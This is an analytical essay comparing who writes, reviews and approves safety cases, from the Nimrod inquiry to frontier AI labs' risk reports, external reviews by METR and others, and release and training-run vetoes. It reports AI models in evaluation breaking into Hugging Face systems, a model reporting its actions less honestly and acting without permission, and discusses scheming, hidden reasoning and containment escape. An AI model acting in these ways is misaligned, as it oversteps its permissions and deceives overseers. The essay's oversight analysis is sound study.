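The audit studies concern a reviewer's signature. In the Nimrod case, the auditor's counterpart is Mahy at QinetiQ, not Lowe at BAE, so the British result is some evidence for making safety reviewers sign in their own names. It is weaker evidence about authors, and almost no evidence about a commander who has to accept the risk.

Auditors also get faster feedback than engineers who sign safety cases. An audit partner signs similar reports year after year, and if he is too lenient, a company he audited may have to correct its accounts or run out of money while he is still in practice. An engineer might sign one safety case for an unfamiliar system and retire before anyone finds out whether she was right. Her reputation then depends mostly on whether her colleagues think she is careful, or on whether she delivers on time.

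An auditor also has detailed accounting rules to compare the books with, whereas the ministry's team had no such rule for grading H73. Having to sign can encourage someone to apply a known method properly, but it can't supply the method or the missing leak records.

Still, the Nimrod safety case failed mainly through lack of attention rather than the limits of engineering knowledge. Putting fuel next to a very hot pipe is an obvious danger, and the people concerned could have learned from BAE's reports that it had not finished the work. On the more favourable reading of the audit evidence, a personal signature makes the signer more attentive.

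### What signing does to the people who sign

Someone who has to sign a document has a reason to read it and an excuse to refuse. It is easier to tell a manager "I can't sign this until I've seen the open hazards" than "I have a bad feeling about this project". If the person refuses, the manager also has to explain the missing signature.

But a signatory can protect herself without making anything safer. She can add so many caveats that no one could say she missed something, or that the document becomes too long for anyone to finish. BAE's notes that further work was necessary were somewhat like this. They recorded that BAE had mentioned the hazards, while its representatives let the customer believe the work was complete. The rise in qualified audit reports is similarly ambiguous, because a nervous partner might add reservations to protect himself. But the accounts in that study also became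 more informative, which suggests that the auditors were not merely being defensive.

Fear of consequences can also make people hide mistakes. Walsh realised that he had overlooked important issues and did not tell his superiors, which Haddon-Cave considered his most serious failing. An inexperienced man in a job beyond him would understandably keep quiet. Haddon-Cave recommended a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but still answer for reckless or dishonest conduct. Without such a culture, requiring Walsh to sign for every hazard might have given him more reason to hide his mistakes.

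A signature can also direct blame towards whoever signed last. Haddon-Cave tried to avoid this by criticising two retired four-star officers for the cuts, as well as the people who worked on the safety case. Even so, a critic of the review argues in *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* that Haddon-Cave chose the wrong senior officers, because the RAF had already cut its direct airworthiness budget by 28% three times in a row from 1991. The site is partisan and its figures are unverified, but if they are right, and each cut applied to what the last had left, about 37% of the budget remained before Cowan took over. The objection is still reasonable, because letters and signatures identify the people who accepted the work, not those who decided how many engineers there would be to do it.

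Naming people did not lead to much formal accountability either. RAF police began to investigate Baber and Eagles in December 2009, and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (2011) reported that Baber was to face trial, but he never did. Owen's *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims* reports that he faced no disciplinary action, and that investigators told the families they were frustrated by his seniority and his refusal to answer questions. He had a right to stay silent, but accountability depends on people explaining what they did, and a threat of prosecution gives them a good reason not to.

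Some of these problems arise because it is unclear what a signature means. A Ministry of Defence procedure distinguishes between people who "agree", "endorse" and "authorise" a safety case report. Those who agree say that the report fairly represents the current situation, "within the scope of knowledge of the signatory", which someone could honestly sign without reading the report. Those who endorse it assert that it meets the relevant policy, procedures and good practice, which is much harder to say without having read it.

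Mahy's position would have been even harder if the form had required him to list the BAE reports he had read, state how many hazards were still open and name the three that worried him most. He would have had to do the reading, leave the form blank or lie, and anyone who compared his answers with BAE's hazard log could have spotted a blank or a lie. Filling in the form properly would have taken perhaps a day. To find out how often a Nimrod leaked fuel, he would still have had to ring Kinloss.

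## Who writes and checks frontier AI risk documents, and what qualifications must they have?

Nobody needs a licence to write a frontier AI risk document. Developers choose the authors, and no equivalent of nuclear licence condition 12 requires those authors to be suitably qualified and experienced. Outsiders now review some of these documents closely, but mostly on terms the developers set.

### Four documents and their credits

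The documents compared here all date from 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI published a system card for its model GPT-5. At Google DeepMind, Phuong and colleagues wrote a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. At Amazon, Krishna and colleagues evaluated the Nova Premier model and concluded that it was safe to release.

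The table goes by the credits, meaning the title page, the list of authors and any outside organisations the developer named.

| Document | Authors | Authors' competence | Independent reviewer | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report | Four named people | Not stated | METR, in a companion review | None listed |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 system card | The company, at launch | Not stated | Outside organisations tested the model | No named person |
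| Google DeepMind's safety case | Nine named people | Not stated | None at publication | None listed |
| Amazon's Nova Premier evaluation | Named researchers | Not stated | Outside specialists tested the model | No named person |

Authors may have been qualified even where the third column is marked "not stated". A nuclear safety case need not include its author's training record either, but an ONR inspector can ask to see it. Readers of a system card have to trust the developer's choice of authors.

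Testing a model is also different from reviewing the argument that it is safe. The laboratory that certified the chemical plant's relief valve had no reason to ask whether the valve was big enough.

Anthropic's pilot report also credits two internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. METR says the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team did the internal review. That team is closest to what IEC 61508 calls an independent department, provided it doesn't report to the authors' managers.

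Anthropic's later reports put less emphasis on individual authors. The title page of its *Risk Report* (February 2026) names only the company. There is a reasonable case for this, since the company controls the model and an individual researcher usually does not, but reviewers still need to know whom to contact with difficult questions.

A good safety case also used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this evidence is weaker now that AI can produce a coherent document without any person understanding the system.

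### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. It relies on donations and takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The first review covered the pilot report and took about ten weeks. A small METR team read the unredacted text, a draft of the internal review and some internal test data, and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. The team also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions the argument depended on (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

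Anthropic had argued that its model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. It based this partly on the model's "chain of thought", the text a model writes while it works through a problem. If a company trains a model on how that text looks, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that it had applied a negligible amount of this training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

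METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, which is reassuring but limited evidence.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR agreed that the risk was low.

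Jurkovic and four colleagues wrote the second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again supplied the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. The reviewers agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but were uncertain about one of the report's four main claims, that the model could not hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests.

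Anthropic also told METR privately that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. A reviewer who only checked whether each error made the model look safer or more dangerous would have missed the reason to worry about the other experiments.

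METR was most critical in its third review, which covered the danger that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic's older tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

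If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, each would have had to choose the lowest answer. Anthropic could then have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance would hardly support a claim of very low risk.

Five employees did not initially choose the lowest answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, but did not contact the people whose answers implied less risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered that question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

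This resembles the handover of the Nimrod safety case, when BAE's representatives gave the impression that unfinished work was complete. Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead, and one survey answer matters much less than an unclassified fire hazard. METR also asked what the summary was based on, whereas QinetiQ signed without reading the reports.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but said the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to show this. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the reviewers relied substantially on other evidence, including their own tests. By then the public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

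That is a sensible way to judge a model already in use, but it would not work for a review that must finish before release. IEC 61508 requires an assessment before the hazard exists. An approver who asked METR's question in January, before the model was public, would have had only METR's tests and Anthropic's report as evidence.

METR's reviews have some other limits:

- Under the terms of the second and third reviews, Anthropic could veto publication. It did not use this power, and METR said it wanted future terms to cover redactions only.
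- METR did not investigate in depth whether AI research would be the first field that models automate, because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. HSE wants staff to be able to refuse work outside their competence, and this is what that looks like in practice.
- Anthropic does not have to commission a review each time. Its scaling policy, the company's version of a safety framework, commits it only to "work towards" comprehensive outside review, according to the blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

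Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can demand an outside review. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that in October METR again questioned the methods in an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

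### The review of the DeepMind case

The reviewers of the DeepMind case had much less access. Six people, mostly from the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, each worked on the review about one day a week for three months. Between them they knew about safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, but some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind did not commission the review, but it clarified the main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, according to Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

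They used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers search an argument for "defeaters", or reasons why it might fail. The safety case's writers have to deal with each one until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

DeepMind's argument was that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth ($S$) at the level of the most skilled humans, and a basic awareness of its own situation ($A$). DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both. If harm requires both, a model that lacks either one is safe from this danger:

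$$(\text{harm} \Rightarrow S \land A) \ \text{ and } \ \lnot(S \land A) \ \Rightarrow \ \text{no harm}$$

In this form the logic is sound, so a critic has to attack one of the two premises. Barrett and colleagues attacked both.

The first premise rests on an analogy with employees. DeepMind assumed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers replied with two accidents in which ordinary checks let a faulty software change through, even though nobody was hiding anything. In 2012, a release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

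CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which they defined as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. A defender of the DeepMind case could also object that both incidents were accidents, while the case concerned deliberate sabotage. But if one careless change can get past the checks, a deliberate one might not need much stealth.

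On the second premise, the reviewers thought DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use.

The reviewers also struggled to find out what the safety case covered. It did not define severe harm, so they had to write their own definition. It was intended for "internal deployment", which could have meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research. If it was research, some of their criticism is harsh, because they judged it by the standard for a real decision. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and blamed the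 gaps on the state of the field.

Before the project's structured work began, each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Barrett and colleagues report in an appendix that the reviewers with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance spotted more of the problems straight away. This is an informal observation about six people, reported without figures, but few others have compared reviewers of an AI safety case.

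The review took about four person-months, part of which the reviewers spent reconstructing information that DeepMind may already have had. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before going further.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for using embedded evaluators. Testing the finished model comes too late to catch dangers that arise while the company is developing it or using it internally, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. The argument is sound, though Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

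OpenAI ran a pilot external review of its AI monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Both researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently reveal what it had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

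In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on independent evaluation.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in carrying this out. In October it began giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by UA.News in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has given up its right to block METR's findings. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data or details of how it builds its models, and METR may say publicly whether it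 thinks a removal was justified.

METR is so far the only evaluator working on these terms. Anthropic's system has two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but may publish without Anthropic's permission. Those in the bottom tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models and in how such assessments go wrong. They should also be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them.

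Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for its work as an evaluator, and the two have also run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. If Accenture annoyed Anthropic, it could lose the joint business as well as the evaluation contract, though an honest evaluator might manage both relationships well.

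On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce for the first phase of its own scheme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the four were good choices but that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge because the organisations would not have employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

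Even when an evaluator has deep access, the public may learn little. In November, separately from the embedded scheme, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, based on interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data. Anthropic let METR reach its own conclusions but removed a lot of detail, partly because it feared helping others go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic may have had good reason to remove the detail, but outsiders then have to rely on METR's competence much as they used to rely on Anthropic's.

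METR also appears in almost every arrangement described here. It has reviewed Anthropic's reports, worked inside both companies and examined incidents at both. That speaks well of it, but if its staff share a blind spot, they could miss the same gap at two leading developers. English reservoirs have a similar problem because they depend on a small group of panel engineers.

None of these arrangements is compulsory. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the FRONTIER Act, a US House proposal that OpenAI supports, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators alone can't change a company's behaviour. Bogen also wanted measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the evaluators find.

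### Competence rules for evaluators and auditors

A few standards and policies cover the competence of people who assess AI, but contain little about the people who write the safety argument.

| Rule or plan | Whom it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, safety and security chapter (2025) | Reviewers, and authors in part | Technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk |
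| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Reviewers only | Competence in auditing AI management systems |
| California's AB 1405 (introduced in 2025) | Reviewers only | Enrolment on a state register of AI auditors |
| British government's roadmap for third-party AI assurance (2025) | Reviewers only | A code of ethics and a skills framework, as first steps towards a profession |

The EU code is the most relevant to frontier models. It is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise that their evaluation teams will have both technical expertise and knowledge of the risk they are testing for. The drafters' examples of suitable backgrounds include a relevant doctorate, having designed a published evaluation method, or three years of work in a relevant field.

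These teams are partly authors, because they produce the evidence and often help select it. But the code sets no comparable qualification for a colleague who turns their results into an argument. A virologist with a doctorate might be excellent at judging a model's advice on growing viruses but much worse at deciding whether 40 tests of that advice justify a claim about millions of users, and her doctorate would not reveal this weakness.

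Signatories must generally also use qualified independent evaluators from outside the company. One of the exceptions covers a developer that has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The drafters were probably right to expect a shortage, and a rule that nobody could satisfy would be useless. But the exception applies when a new kind of danger has few experts, whereas under IEC 61508 competence should be considered more carefully when the work is new.

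ISO/IEC 42006 sets competence requirements for auditors at firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An auditor who meets these requirements can judge whether a developer has proper procedures for assessing risk, but the certificate does not establish that any particular model is safe.

AB 1405 instead provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. These help clients identify auditors and complain about them, but a register doesn't show that auditors are competent unless someone tests the applicants. The panel engineers who certify reservoirs are also on a government list, but they must first satisfy experienced members of their profession. California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, largely leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. *Trust but Verify*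 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says the state still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

The British roadmap comes closest to proposing a profession. The government planned to bring together interested organisations to write a code of ethics and work out what skills an assurance provider needs, with certification or registration as a possible later step. That order makes sense because examiners have to agree on what to test before they can test anyone. So for now, a British company that wants an AI safety argument checked has to judge for itself whether the checker is competent.

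In their review of the DeepMind case, Barrett and colleagues recommend that the most experienced member lead a review team, and that the other members suit the particular safety case. They say a new team should first attend a workshop with a safety case specialist, then review a small case that another team has already examined and compare the two sets of findings. This is quite close to the kind of test ONR prefers, because people have to do part of the real job. A developer could test its own safety case writers in a similar way, by giving them a finished case with a known flaw and seeing who finds it.

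## Who approves a frontier AI safety argument inside the company?

Outside reviewers such as METR can tell an AI developer that its safety argument is weak, but they can't stop a launch. Someone inside the company has to decide whether to launch the model and accept the residual risk. The site director did this at the chemical plant, and the chief executive, who has customers waiting, does it at OpenAI.

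### How OpenAI approves a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas must have adequate safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability must have them during development too.

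Suppose OpenAI wants to launch a new model. Staff run automated tests, which suggest that the model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. The staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group could ask for deeper tests, but it concludes that the model has reached the High capability level in cybersecurity.

Staff then write a Safeguards Report, the closest thing in this process to a safety case. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each one to safeguards, gives evidence that the safeguards work and assesses the remaining risk. Suppose OpenAI expects 200,000 requests a month for help with an attack, and a filter blocks 99% of them. About 2,000 would get through. The group might decide that this is too many and recommend offering the model only to vetted security firms for the first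 three months.

The group can't enforce its recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. He can reject the recommendation and launch on Thursday. He can also decide without the group, since OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but the framework does not require either to act before the launch, so the 2,000 requests a month may already be getting through by the time the committee meets.

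Earlier in the process, the group gives final approval to the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when that is in doubt. These decisions matter because a launch outside the framework doesn't need a Capabilities Report.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and decides whom to reappoint. The framework calls for a diversity of perspectives but sets no qualifications for members. It also tells the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is reasonable advice for getting busy executives to listen, but members who need reappointment each year may follow it too readily.

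British nuclear sites have a similar arrangement, in which the safety committee only advises and a manager approves the safety case. But that manager works under a regulator that can set a hold point and demand the documents. OpenAI's framework at least specifies which post makes the decision, but it also allows for a designee, so outsiders may not know who accepted the risk of a particular launch.

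OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, covers many of the same launches as its Preparedness Framework. It applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that killed 200 hospital patients would meet that threshold but fall short of "severe harm" under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises to record why it considers the risks acceptable and what could foreseeably make that reasoning fail, which is good safety case practice. But the framework assigns responsibility to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI governs deployment.

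In August 2026 OpenAI conceded that its Preparedness Framework was out of date and said it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### The Hugging Face incident

The rewrite followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI models that the company was evaluating gained access to the internet, exploited vulnerabilities, broke into parts of the AI company Hugging Face's systems and accessed a limited amount of private data. OpenAI described it as its most severe incident of this kind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*.

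Months earlier, two employees had emailed OpenAI executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no security measures. This account comes from the employees and from messages seen by The New York Times, whose article DT Next ran as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company takes all such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The two employees were evidently able to raise their concerns with executives, but they had no power to stop the tests.

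### Vetoes over training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines that would give some people that power. They cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest description of the approval process outside OpenAI's own post. The safety case should cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors what it does. Another team member then writes a dissent report, identifying weaknesses in the case and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond to the report.

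A good dissent report might point out that the team tested its containment with last year's model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends testing containment with snapshots from current frontier runs. An older model's failure to escape doesn't show that a more capable one would fail too.

The case next goes to several senior leaders, including the research lead or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each should be able to veto the run alone, which is a much stronger power than the Safety Advisory Group has over a release.

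The senior leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and IT之家 reports that this should count in their performance reviews. The board's committee and auditors should be able to see and check the safety case. The developer should have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new hole in the containment.

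The guidelines cover a model's training but not its later use inside or outside the company. They might not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened during an evaluation. A reviewer with the power to veto a model's training run could still have had no formal say over a test of the finished model.

OpenAI partly closed this gap in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research (including testing), use by employees, and release to customers. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also reports introducing safety cases and requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

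These statements describe practice, whereas the vetoes, dissent reports and performance reviews come from the September guidelines, which OpenAI said it was still implementing. The November post also uses softer language about approval: the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee "may" review and oversee the company's conclusions, which leaves open who decides when they must.

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI announced that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had reported its actions less honestly than its predecessor and had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission. According to Mowshowitz, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision to The Wall Street Journal. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a finished model, but it is weaker evidence that safety staff can overrule the business,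 because the chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would not have been good for users anyway.

### How much the three vetoes are worth

Three vetoes should be better than one, but only if the people who hold them can reach different conclusions. The research lead's veto adds the least, because the guidelines also list research leads and research vice-presidents among the people in charge of a run. One of them could therefore review a safety case for which they are accountable. If they had serious doubts, they could decline to start the run without needing a veto.

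The head of safety is in a harder position. In July 2026 the previous head, Johannes Heidecke, left, and OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of safety systems and reported to her, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). If Glaese is the vice-president who reviews a run, she and her subordinate hold two of the three vetoes.

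OpenAI has put safety under a research leader twice in less than two years, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that integration would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. He has a point, since a safety team that first sees a model a week before release can do little except object. But the team also needs to be able to refuse approval, which is why the British nuclear industry generally gives its internal oversight staff line managers outside operations.

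Product schedules also affect the people who handle security. Employees told The New York Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. In July Brockman also took over the ChatGPT product business. A military duty holder is likewise responsible for both operations and safety, but works under an outside regulator.

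Putting safety into performance reviews should help somewhat, because it would give a leader whose bonus depends on the launch at least one reason to slow down, but much depends on what the review measures. A run with a one in 50 chance of causing a serious incident will finish without one 98% of the time, so a manager who counts only incidents would reward nearly all leaders of such runs, including those who never read the dissent report. It would be better to judge the safety case itself, before anyone knows how the run turned out.

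The dissent report depends on people being willing to write it. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without the evidence. But even if OpenAI was right about all three, the dismissals may make a junior employee less willing to criticise a vice-president's training run.

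David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the same period. In an essay published on 3 October, he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule and wrote that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. This is one former employee's opinion, but few people have written as many of these reports. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

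Mowshowitz would also like the board and members of the technical staff to hold vetoes, so that the power is not limited to one level of management. The board is the stronger suggestion because its members don't report to the vice-president of research, although they depend on staff to explain what they are approving.

A board committee's independence depends on who sits on it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, set up in 2024, made recommendations about the company's critical safety decisions. Its original members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, along with the head of security and several senior researchers, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

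### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, and every version up to 2.2 kept that commitment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists the post among the measures for carrying out the policy across the company.

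Jared Kaplan took the post after the policy's first year. He was already a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, the website AI Productivity reports. The company also set out to hire a head of responsible scaling to coordinate work between teams.

Kaplan was well qualified to understand a safety argument, and a co-founder can refuse a colleague's request more easily than a new employee can. But the chief science officer also helps lead the research that the policy was meant to restrain. A chemical plant's head of production would likewise have both relevant knowledge and conflicting duties if made responsible for the relief valve.

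The conflict became visible in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the company's promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Kaplan defended the change to Time magazine, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This reflects a serious argument that if only the careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. But the argument is mainly about competition, and a safety officer with no other job might have left it to someone else to make.

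On Mowshowitz's reading, four parties can block a big advance in capabilities under version 3.0 of the policy: the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust makes this structure different from OpenAI's because it helps choose the board and is not part of the management that wants to launch the model. The policy also requires risk reports to review past decisions, so a later report might show that an approver was wrong.

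Mowshowitz calls these "soft" commitments, since Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, and it often does. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, and about six weeks later Anthropic replaced it with version 3.4, published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this quickly, but it also means that an approver could help rewrite a rule they find inconvenient instead of breaking it.

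On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He announced it in an essay under his own name, so it is clear whom to ask if the company resumes releases too early.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

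Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also publish safety frameworks. METR compared twelve such frameworks in December 2025 and found some provision for accountability in all of them. But its definition was broad enough to include an intention to set up internal or external oversight, so a company could meet it without saying who must approve a model.

METR also recorded which frameworks contain conditions for stopping work. Google DeepMind's and Meta's had conditions for halting both the development and the deployment of a model. METR listed xAI's only among those with conditions for halting deployment. The difference matters if, as at Hugging Face, the danger comes from a model the company has not yet released.

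Someone has to judge whether a condition for stopping has been met. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and "cannot be mitigated". An engineer who has spent six months on the safeguards and one who thinks they will never work could disagree in good faith about whether that point has been reached.

xAI relies more heavily on numerical benchmarks, which seem to leave less to anybody's judgement. But someone has to choose the test and the pass mark, and xAI describes its thresholds only as ones it "may utilize".

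All three companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team that tests whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. These checks resemble financial auditing, and like an audit they happen alongside the decision to launch. The accord doesn't specify who makes that decision. It also carries no penalties, and no government agency supervises it.

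### The approvers compared

The last column of this table combines METR's survey with the accord, because the accord's commitments apply to all three companies.

| | OpenAI, releases | OpenAI, training runs (September guidelines) | Anthropic | Google, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
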